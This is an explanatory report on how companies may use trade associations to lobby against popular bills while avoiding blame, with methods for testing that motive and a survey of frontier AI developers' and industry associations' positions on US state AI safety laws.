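According to Toenshoff, this worry arises because lobbying can do a lot of damage on the rare occasions when the public notices it, and the people in charge of lobbying and public image would be held responsible. A lobbyist could therefore want to avoid a scandal that would do the company very little harm. Letting the association speak is safer for that lobbyist, even when the company as a whole would do better by speaking for itself.

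Fear of blame doesn't show that a company used an association to escape it, because the company could instead drop its opposition or change its mind. The representative was also describing other people's feelings, and an association has an interest in believing that its members need protection. The interviews make the motive in GMA's minutes seem less unusual, but they don't show how often companies act on it.

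### Why exposed cases can't show how common shielding is

The grocery case proves that companies sometimes use an association to avoid blame, and McCoy's remarks are good evidence that at least one other large company has done something similar. The insurers' payments fit this pattern but don't prove the motive. Only the food companies clearly feared losing customers, the fear Toenshoff's theory is about. ExxonMobil and probably the insurers were more concerned about politicians.

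None of this tells us whether shielding is rare or routine, because the number of cases that come to light depends on two unknowns:

exposed cases = cases of shielding × chance that a case is exposed

We can't tell from the four exposed cases how common shielding is. There would be 40 cases in total if one in ten were exposed, and 4,000 if one in a thousand were.

These cases are also unlikely to be typical. GMA had to hand over its minutes because it had put money into a ballot campaign in a state with strict disclosure laws. The insurers' payment was so large that it stood out in a tax return, and even then Bloomberg needed a source to identify the donor. Greenpeace and the congressional Democrats investigated oil companies because they already suspected them. A chemical company that asks its association's committee to oppose an obscure but unpopular rule would probably never face a subpoena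 or a fake recruiter.

Internal documents may not state why a company lobbied through an association, so the absence of a written motive is weak evidence that the company wasn't trying to avoid blame. GMA's staff were unusually explicit, perhaps because they were asking companies for money and anonymity was part of the offer. GMA's $18 million penalty gives other associations good reason not to put such motives in writing, and investors' reaction to the ALEC leak gives companies another reason to be careful.

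These problems make shielding look rarer than it is, but selective publication can make it look more common. Journalists and prosecutors publish the documents that support an accusation. A reporter would have no story if the minutes of a hundred associations showed only that members had disagreed about a bill or hadn't thought about reputation.

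## How can shielding be told apart from innocent explanations?

Few investigators will see minutes as frank as the Grocery Manufacturers Association's. Most start with an association's letter against a popular bill and a member company that has said nothing about it. This could be shielding, but there are several more ordinary explanations. Some of these account for why a company that agrees with its association lets it speak on the company's behalf, and others for why the two disagree.

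### When the company agrees with its association

Lobbying through an association saves a company money and is often more effective than lobbying alone. For *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy*, Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson (2015) interviewed ten people, including association staff, campaigners and a former aide to a member of the European Parliament. They found that policymakers tend to give an association's views more weight than a single company's, partly because an association can claim to represent tens or hundreds of thousands of jobs. They also cite answers to CDP in which 61% of companies, and 77% of the very largest, said they used associations to influence climate policy. Because the practice is so common, it is weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid blame.

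The kind of bill matters too. *Conflict and salience as drivers of corporate lobbying* argues that companies tend to lobby alone when an issue causes a lot of conflict and attracts little public attention. If so, companies should leave the lobbying to their association when a prominent bill unites the industry. Toenshoff's theory predicts the same if the industry's position is unpopular. If the position is popular, the first theory still predicts that companies will leave the lobbying to their association, whereas Toenshoff's predicts that a company that cares about its reputation will want to speak up.

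A company may also favour regulation but sincerely object to a particular bill. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote a rule requiring companies to report on climate matters, the Business Roundtable opposed it. It said its members were committed to fighting climate change, but the rule was too broad and exceeded the SEC's legal powers. A company could honestly hold both views, but that would not explain why it keeps quiet. Even a company that sincerely thinks a popular bill is badly drafted may prefer that someone else say so.

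### When the company disagrees with its association

An association that needs nearly all its members to agree often settles for what the most reluctant ones can accept. A campaigner told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that associations make general, "least common denominator" points, and that their main job is to stop things from happening. The need for agreement is a better explanation for a vague letter in favour of the status quo than for a detailed attack on a bill that most members could accept.

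In other associations, a few members dominate. Interviewees described how BusinessEurope, which represents business in general at EU level, made its climate policy in working groups led by the most interested companies. Most of the experts in the relevant group came from energy-intensive companies, and some had been there for years. *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) quotes an American executive who said that climate policy is existential for fossil fuel companies but a "nice to have" for most other members. The dominant companies in such an association may be shielding while the rest are not, so an investigator has to examine each member separately.

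Staff may also act without much guidance from members. A representative of a utility company told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that some associations have a strong central office because they cannot canvass 3,500 people on every question. Association staff denied acting independently of members. "Anything we do is agreed by the membership," one said, though another admitted to occasionally prodding members' views. Members have a reason to blame the staff, who in turn want to keep their members and so have a reason to deny it. WRI's *6 Ways to Prevent Greenwashing and Risks from Trade Associations* adds that career lobbyists, with their next job in mind, may be more loyal to the status quo among their peers than to their current employer.

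Some members don't know what their association is saying. Large companies can belong to hundreds of associations, as Metzger and Moss noted, and small ones may lack the staff to follow even one. Departments may also not talk to each other. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which promotes corporate climate action, told Meager that a board can approve a climate target without anybody telling the company's tax and regulatory teams or its outside lobbyists. Ignorance is a much less convincing excuse for a company that sits on the association's board or has already been asked about its position by a journalist.

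None of this explains why a company that disagrees with its association would keep quiet, especially when it could easily put its disagreement on record without resigning. One association representative told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that the association's official position papers nearly always have a footnote naming a dissenting organisation. In 2013 and 2014 Shell told CDP that its views were only partly consistent with those of FuelsEurope, the oil refiners' association, which supported the EU's carbon market but not "backloading", a plan to postpone the sale of some emission permits. Unilever also reported disagreeing about backloading with Cefic, the chemical industry's association.

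Companies can also dissent more quietly. A campaigner recalled that someone had given campaign groups a leaked draft of an association's letter, apparently to express displeasure with it, and that the association never sent the letter. Outsiders could not tell a company that leaked such a draft from one that had said nothing.

### Staying for the sake of other issues

A company that dislikes its association's position on one bill may stay because it agrees with the association on everything else. Meager interviewed former sustainability chiefs from three large American technology companies. All three said they had regularly felt that trade associations, above all the US Chamber of Commerce, misrepresented their companies' views on climate policy. One, who spoke anonymously, told Sustainable Views that the Chamber was closely aligned with technology companies on cyber security, data privacy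 and tax. The company's government affairs team acknowledged the conflict over climate but thought these benefits outweighed it.

Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, called this argument a "cop-out". He said associations depend on companies' fees, so companies can and should tell them to stop obstructing progressive policies. Freed is probably right that large members have more influence than they use, particularly if several of them act together. But he is addressing companies' responsibility rather than their motive. If the former executive's account is accurate, the company was paying for climate lobbying that it didn't want, which may be blameworthy but is not shielding.

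In 2009 several companies, including Apple, left the Chamber within two weeks because it opposed limits on carbon emissions. Another former sustainability chief doubted that leaving achieves much, since news coverage soon ends and lasting change has to come from inside. ClimateVoice, a non-profit that encourages employees to press their companies on climate policy, accepts that most companies cannot realistically leave an association over climate alone.

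The benefits of membership don't explain why a company would stay silent when it disagrees with its association, because companies can disagree publicly and remain members. Meager reports that at least 37 companies have said in public filings that their position differs from their associations', and they remain members. Salesforce, Microsoft and Google publicly backed California's proposed climate disclosure rules while the state's chamber of commerce was fighting them. So if a company says it disagreed with its association but stayed for the tax policy, an investigator should ask where it recorded the disagreement at the time.

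### What lobbying records show

Federal lobbying reports are the obvious place to start in the United States. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), organisations that lobby Congress must report every quarter which bills and specific issues they worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and which of their lobbyists were active, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. That omission matters most, because a company and its association that list the same bill may have been on opposite sides.

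The spending figures are not much better for this purpose, because a company's lobbying total combines what it spent in its own name with what it spent through associations. The company must ask each association what share of the company's dues pays for lobbying, and add that share to its total.

Associations do have to name some of the members behind their lobbying. The rule covers any member that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and also "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. In 2008 an association's general counsel complained in Roll Call's *Organizations Struggle With New Disclosure Rules for Members* (2008) that the phrase was so vague that it seemed almost impossible to apply. The current guidance tries to clarify it with invented examples, which also show how a member can stay off the list:

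| Member's role in the association | Must the association name it? |
|---|---|
| Pays $20,000 a year towards lobbying and sits on the board of a 20-member association that exists largely to lobby | Yes |
| Pays $20,000 a year towards lobbying and sits on the board of a 1,000-member association, where the board only approves the lobbying budget | No |
| Helps plan the lobbying strategy but pays dues of only $1,000 a month | No |
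| Pays $30,000 a month towards lobbying, informally hands over a list of its priorities and answers lobbyists' occasional questions | No |

The last member spends $360,000 a year on the association's lobbying and has told the association what to lobby for, yet the law treats that member as passive. The Lobbying Disclosure Act also lets an association leave an active member out of its filing if its website lists that member, unless the member has a substantial share of control over the lobbying, which House guidance generally puts at 20%. An association can therefore publish its full membership list without revealing which members help run its lobbying.

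State registers differ in whether they show which side a lobbyist took. In New York, lobbyists report every two months on the subjects and bill numbers they have worked on, but not on their positions. *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026), by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, supports a bill that would change this and notes that Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin already require lobbyists to disclose their positions. Colorado's categories include "monitoring", according to the group's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). Without that category, a company that is only following a bill can look like one that is fighting it. The New York bill passed the Senate in 2026 but not the Assembly, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy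 Bills* (2026).

California's lobbying reports also list the bills lobbied on without giving the position taken. But the legislature's committees publish an analysis of each bill they consider, which usually names the organisations that have registered support or opposition. This makes California one of the better places to compare a company's positions with those of its trade associations. A company that made its case only in private meetings would not appear in these analyses.

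The EU Transparency Register was voluntary when Fagan-Watson and colleagues used it. Since 2021 the EU institutions have required lobbyists to register before certain activities, such as meeting a commissioner. Entries show which associations a company belongs to, which proposals it follows and roughly what it spends, but they have no field for whether it supports a proposal. The register is more useful for checking whether a company could have lobbied alone. Toenshoff used it to compare Volkswagen's lobbying staff in Brussels with Bosch's.

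Germany's register contains more detail, including what a company wants, as in Volkswagen's and Bosch's mildly worded entries on Euro 7.

### Money, meetings and other traces

American associations publish annual tax filings that show their income, spending and grants to other groups. They have never had to publish their donors' names, as the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback* explains. Until May 2020 they had to give the names to the tax authority. Now they only have to report the amounts and keep the names on file in case of an examination, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). An unusually large contribution can still stand out, as the health insurers' did.

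Some companies voluntarily publish how much they pay each association, or how much of that goes to lobbying. These figures show which associations a company could plausibly influence, but they show little about any one bill, because ordinary dues fund work on every issue the association follows. A sudden increase in the year of a big campaign is more informative because it may be an earmarked payment, but the company may also have grown and moved into a higher dues band.

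Freedom of information requests are among the few ways to discover that a company has praised a bill in public and attacked it in private. They rarely reveal what a company told its association, because those messages don't normally end up in government files. Campaigners told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that the same person might represent an association one day and a member company the next. A meeting note that names only the association may therefore still record a conversation with a company's employee, so investigators should check who attended.

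### Association reviews

In an association review, a company compares its policy positions with those of its associations and publishes the result. Dozens of companies now do this for climate policy, usually in their sustainability reports. Gogol told Meager that this was ultimately due to investor pressure. Between January and November 2024, shareholders filed at least 54 resolutions asking companies to report on their climate lobbying, including lobbying through associations.

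The obvious weakness of these reviews is that companies carry them out themselves. WRI, a research organisation, looked at the reviews that many oil and gas companies had done over about two years. It said all of them contained notable errors in judging whether an association's position conflicted with the company's, and it attributed the errors to the lack of an independent reviewer. It recommends that companies hire an outside auditor and commit in advance to how they will respond to any conflict.

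The wording of a review can also make a conflict look smaller. Unilever told CDP that Cefic's position on climate change was "more or less consistent with our own", but to its credit added that the two disagreed about backloading. A company that gave only the first half of that answer would have left out a disagreement over an actual policy decision, and readers would have had no way to know.

Reviews are still useful to an investigator because they record what the company says its own position is and show that it has looked at its association's. A company that has published a review of an association cannot easily claim later that it didn't know what the association was lobbying for. If the review leaves out the one bill that the association fought hardest, the omission is worth asking about, though a review that covers only broad principles will leave out every bill.

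WRI also suggests that a company could promise its association a bonus for achieving a defined climate outcome, and deduct the same amount from the next year's dues if it doesn't. Doing so would reveal more than any review. Earmarked money is therefore not suspicious in itself, and an investigator has to find out what it was for.

### How to compare a company with its association

The comparison should begin with a single version of a single bill, because legislators rewrite bills and a letter opposing the first draft may not apply to the last. New York's bill on lobbyists' positions, for example, went through three versions after its introduction in March 2026, as New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9557B* (2026) shows. If an association opposed an early draft and a member supported the final one, they may not have disagreed.

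The next step is to check whether the company was a member on the date of the association's letter. Companies join and leave, so someone using a current list could blame a company for a letter sent before it joined. Archived copies of the association's website usually show who was a member at the time. The type of membership is also useful to know, because an associate member may have no vote.

The investigator should then code the company's position and the association's separately, preferably with two people who don't see each other's work. Someone who has just read a fierce letter from an association is likely to read a member's mild statement as more supportive of regulation than it is. The four positions in the New York proposal make a good scale: support, support with amendments, opposition, and opposition unless amended. "Monitoring" and "no statement found" should be separate categories,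 and any entry of "no statement found" should list the places the investigator searched.

It is worth looking for signs of what the company did inside the association only after that. These include a board seat, a place on the committee that handled the bill, extra payments, and dissent in a footnote or a filing. The company's later behaviour also matters but is easy to misread. A company that resigns once a position makes the news may have disagreed all along, or may have been happy with the position until people found out.

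The last step is to compare how the same company behaves on other bills. The bills should cost the company about as much, attract similar public attention and divide the industry to a similar degree, but differ in how popular the company's position is. A poll should establish that popularity before anyone checks who spoke. The association should also have argued for what the company wanted each time. Comparing Volkswagen's behaviour on Euro 7 and on the engine phase-out does not meet this last condition, because its associations opposed the phase-out.

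Bills that hardly anyone has heard of are harder to match but worth including, because they show how often the company speaks when its reputation isn't at stake. In this invented example, three companies each agreed with their association on 30 bills:

| | Silent when position was unpopular | Silent when few people noticed | Silent when position was popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
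| Company B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Company C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All three companies were equally quiet about their unpopular positions. Company B leaves nearly everything to its association, probably to save money. Company C is normally quiet too, but speaks up when doing so would earn it credit. Only Company A normally speaks for itself and goes quiet when its position is unpopular, which is the pattern expected from shielding. An investigator who left out the obscure bills could not tell A from C.

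Few companies have a record long enough for a table like this, and a pattern across only two or three bills could easily be chance. Investigators also usually have to infer a company's preferences from how each bill would have affected its business.

### Which observations help

The next table compares shielding with the main alternative explanations. "Outvoted or bypassed" means that other members or the staff led the association to take a position the company didn't want, and the company stayed for other reasons. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how likely each observation would be if a given explanation were true.

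| Observation | Shielding | Saving money | Objects only to this bill | Outvoted or bypassed | Unaware | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the association | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain | No |
| Says nothing about the bill | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Certain | Hardly |
| Stays a member after the position makes news | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Hardly |
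| Has a seat on the association's board | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Only against "unaware" |
| Criticises the bill in its own name | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, against shielding |
| Openly disagrees with the association | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Yes, against shielding |
| Speaks only when its position is popular | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Yes |
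| Makes an extra payment earmarked for the campaign | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, especially if secret |
| Privately asks the association to keep its name out of it | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, most of all |

Membership lists and press releases are the easiest evidence to check but the least useful for telling the explanations apart. The company would be on the membership list under nearly every explanation, and under most there would be no press release.

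When a company speaks only on popular positions, its silence on the others is harder to explain away, but it can still be innocent. A company that dislikes public quarrels might speak up when it agrees with its association and say nothing when it has lost the argument. If the association's unpopular positions are mostly ones the company opposed, the company will look as if it is hiding behind the association. The comparison should therefore include only bills on which the company and its association wanted the same thing.

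An earmarked payment is good evidence that a company wanted the position, since few companies pay extra for lobbying they oppose or haven't heard of. It is weaker evidence of why the company used the association, because members can pool money for a campaign openly. The Grocery Manufacturers Association's account is convincing evidence of shielding because the minutes connect the payments with anonymity. Likewise, a company that privately tells its association to fight a bill has shown what it wants, but not that it wants to hide this unless it also asks to stay anonymous. Even then, it may be hiding from politicians or investors rather than customers.

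### A worked example

Investigators can keep track of how much each piece of evidence should change their minds by using odds. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the company is shielding, divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is innocent. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a ratio above 1 favours shielding.

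Suppose an association opposes a popular law, and an investigator initially puts the odds that a well-known member company is shielding at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The investigator first finds that the company has said nothing about the law, and then that it made an extra payment earmarked for the association's campaign against the law.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of shielding | Probability |
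|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The company is silent | 1.3 | 1.3 to 3 | 30% |
| It made an earmarked payment | 6 | 7.8 to 3 | 72% |

Silence barely changes the probability of shielding, but the payment makes shielding much more likely than not. The chance of an innocent explanation is still more than one in four, so an investigator publishing at this point should report the payment as a fact and the motive as an inference.

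The 1.3 is Toenshoff's silence rate for consumer-facing companies when associations strongly opposed climate policy (33.5%) divided by the rate for other companies (26%). Because this compares types of company rather than motives, and many of the consumer-facing companies presumably had nothing to hide, the ratio could be higher for companies that really are shielding. If it were 3, silence alone would raise the odds of shielding to even. The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation shielding is compared with. For example, a company that has never heard of the bill will always be silent, so silence can't distinguish it from one that is shielding.

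The ratio of 6 is invented. It would be right if, for example, 30% of silent companies that were shielding made such payments and 5% of other silent companies did. Both percentages must cover only silent companies because the investigator has already taken the silence into account. An investigator who picked the company because it was silent, and set the starting odds with that in mind, should not count the silence again. The payment would then raise the odds of shielding from 1:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

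Failing to find a payment should change the odds much less than finding one, because such payments are rarely visible. Suppose an investigator would discover only one in ten of them. The chance of finding nothing would be 97% for a company that was shielding and 99.5% for one that wasn't. The probability of shielding, which was 30.2% after accounting for the silence, would fall only to 29.7% after an unsuccessful search.

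## What have AI developers and their associations each said about safety laws?

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have asked for regulation for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Several American states have since proposed AI safety laws, which would require frontier developers to disclose, assess or reduce the risk of severe harm from their models. Trade associations have opposed most of these laws. The developers have taken different sides, and some have publicly backed a bill while an association they belonged to criticised it.

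### General calls and public opinion

A company that asks for regulation in general has not promised to support any particular law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compiled the leading developers' policy positions up to mid-2025. It reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 for lighter duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act. OpenAI argued that a model like GPT-4 should face strict duties only if someone adapted it for a specific use. The institute found no public information about Anthropic lobbying on the Act.

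In 2026 the calls became more detailed. On 2 June OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework that included what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In late July more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released a public letter, which Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists among that month's calls for regulation.

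In September, AI leaders were still warning about rapidly advancing models when the governor of Massachusetts called for federal rules, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). Semafor reported around the same time that frontier developers were giving congressional staff feedback on a bipartisan Senate bill whose text was not yet public. Outsiders can't compare that feedback with what the companies say publicly.

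Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the provisions of one Californian bill, SB 1047, had strong support in several statewide polls. Support was even stronger among tech workers. But those polls are from 2024 and concern a single bill, so they are weak evidence of public opinion on the audits and evaluations that states proposed two years later. The association TechNet published its own poll in April 2025. The headline findings, which did not concern safety laws, were that Americans saw technology as key to the country's competitiveness and opposed breaking up American tech companies.

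Legislators behave as if AI safety laws are popular. The Illinois House passed one unanimously in 2026. Lawmakers increasingly see fighting the AI industry as an electoral advantage, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. This is only indirect evidence that the laws are popular, since a legislator can also vote for a bill that few voters have heard of.

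### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model in 2024. Their developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut it down in an emergency.

TechNet, a national network of technology executives, opposed the bill. Its members in August 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to Lovely. When OpenAI joined, TechNet's president said the company's membership would strengthen the association's position in working with lawmakers on AI regulation. According to TechNet, she welcomed Anthropic in vaguer terms, looking forward to policies that would help the US "win the next era of innovation". Google has had a more senior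 role. Around April 2025, TechNet listed Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, among its leaders, along with his counterpart at Amazon.

TechNet and other associations argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that California should wait for national standards. Lovely objected that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation and to reverse the executive order those standards came from.

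OpenAI at first took no public position on the bill. On 14 August 2024, while the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly, an OpenAI spokeswoman opposed it in *The New York Times*. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. OpenAI also argued that the bill could drive advanced research abroad, according to the Future of Life Institute.

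Google and Meta opposed the bill in their own names. Google registered its position with the legislature as "oppose unless amended". Meta registered only "concerns", which understated its opposition. It was lobbying against the bill, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had publicly asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry.

A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, said California should probably pass the bill.

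Anthropic's position changed as the bill did. In July 2024 it registered "support if amended" and asked for extensive changes. Most importantly, it wanted the state not to enforce safety rules before any harm had occurred. Developers would instead write their own safety plans, and would share liability for a catastrophe if their plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to it. Wiener said he was positive about most of Anthropic's proposals but reluctant to fully accept the one on enforcement.

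Legislators then softened the bill, partly as Anthropic had suggested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic remained formally neutral on the final version.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lovely had written that some developers were "letting trade associations speak for them". This describes OpenAI's public conduct until mid-August, but any suggestion that OpenAI planned it is an inference.

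### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts, and in 2025 Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. California Assembly staff described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

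Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It said it would prefer federal rules to differing state ones, but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had agreed on them. It also contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so its support for SB 53 did not mean it had changed its mind about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 53. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta said it was a step in the right direction but could be improved.

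New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and three associations tried to stop it. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. They argued that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, wrote to state leaders objecting to the bill's scope and approach. At the time, Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to both CCIA and Tech:NYC, Microsoft belonged to Tech:NYC, and Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance.

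These companies' own positions on the RAISE Act are harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute writes that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups". It writes only that groups with ties to Google opposed the act, although its evidence for both companies includes the same CCIA letter. The wording about Google is safer, because an association's letter doesn't show which members asked for it. Jack Clark, a member of Anthropic's policy staff, publicly criticised the act.

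Hochul signed a revised version in late 2025. The legislature's version had required outside audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says negotiators quietly removed that requirement after months of talks in which industry had a lot of influence. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says instead that New York kept a single audit, due when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Either way, New York did not require yearly audits, which became the main dispute in Illinois.

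### Two Illinois bills

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on who should be liable for a catastrophe caused by AI (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from legal claims over large-scale harm. Anthropic lobbied against it, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Both companies took sides in their own names, although the bill OpenAI supported was easy to portray as self-serving.

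They agreed on another bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires a published framework and incident reports. It was also the first American law to require annual independent audits, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could pass the audit and still release a risky model.

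OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. In April OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create a national direction by aligning their laws.

The associations concentrated on the audits. On 20 May TechNet's representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, said the requirement was impossible to meet in the time allowed (Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 26 May). A week later Bos asked Pritzker to veto the whole bill or, failing that, to strike out one subsection. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, also opposed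 the bill.

In *SB 315* (2026), CCIA requested a veto on 5 June. It argued that there was no credible system of AI auditors and no recognised certification, licensing or oversight for them, so companies would have to comply with a process the state had not yet built. It wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do.

CCIA was right that auditing frontier developers was a young field, but the audits do not start until 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that this left enough time to prepare, especially for an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own promises. The legal requirement would also give people a reason to become auditors.

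TechNet objected to the bill and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, so the association probably disagreed with two of its own members. Both companies belonged to TechNet in August 2024, but it is unknown whether either was still a member in May 2026. Google and Meta belonged to CCIA in 2025, and their own positions on SB 315 are unknown.

### Evaluations in Massachusetts

On 1 July 2026, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed a Massachusetts proposal for annual audits in a letter titled *H 5227, Section 106* (2026). The letter repeats most of CCIA's Illinois letter word for word. It ends with an offer to work with "the General Assembly", which is the name of the Illinois legislature, while the Massachusetts legislature is called the General Court.

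The main addition was a warning about burdens on small businesses and startups, although the audits applied only to large frontier developers. In *House Bill 5562, Amendment 166* (2026), CCIA and SIIA used the same arguments against a similar amendment in the House. A reused letter is weaker evidence that members considered the particular bill, though associations have good reason to reuse letters when states copy each other's bills.

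The House passed its economic development bill on 8 July with no rules for frontier AI. Later that month the state Senate added a much stricter set to its own version. Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a large developer would have to:

- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days
- pay for an annual audit of its compliance with most of the law's other requirements
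- have outside evaluators assess its models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and could question its staff. They would assess how far the models could automate AI research and say whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report. The developer could pay them market rates but could not make payment depend on the result. The attorney general would write standards for evaluators, which partly answers the associations' complaint that nobody had set any. But the audits and evaluations could start on 1 January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to develop the plan for those standards.

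*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself opposed the Massachusetts provision on evaluations. The state could not use the findings of those evaluations to halt development. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared.

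PYMNTS reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking for a requirement like the one in Illinois. This is consistent with what OpenAI had told Illinois about aligning state laws, but not with its opposition a year earlier to SB 53, which required less than the Illinois law.

Anthropic called the provision "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The campaign groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. Google was among its opponents, according to a September report in The Information that PYMNTS summarised. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as disagreeing with other big technology companies over the proposal.

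The Massachusetts High Technology Council, a state business association, asked legislators to drop the testing and audit provisions or revise them substantially. Writing for the council in *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, Mahoney (2026) argued that a regime found only in Massachusetts would make the state less attractive for AI research. The request takes up about a page of a letter that also covers housing, tax and fees for new companies. It is unknown whether any frontier developer belonged to the council.

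The provision is not yet law. Legislators from both chambers have been negotiating a final bill since 30 July, and *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they had still not agreed on one as of 3 December. The bill will fail unless both chambers pass an agreed version by 5 January 2027. Governor Healey, whose own proposal did not include the provision, would also have to accept it.

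### Federal preemption

A federal law could override, or preempt, all of these state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI supported preemption in their own submissions to the federal government that year, arguing that conflicting state rules would slow innovation. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards.

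CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS, an association of internet and telecoms companies, also supported preemption. Google, Meta and OpenAI openly took the same position as their associations on this issue. Meta and some OpenAI executives also funded political action committees, which are separate from trade associations. Congress rejected the moratorium after governors, state attorneys general and state legislators objected, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed.

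Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework favoured light regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta and Microsoft, as well as the trade associations TechNet, NetChoice, SIIA, INCOMPAS, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on the list. They may have disagreed with the framework, not been asked, or left public support to their associations.

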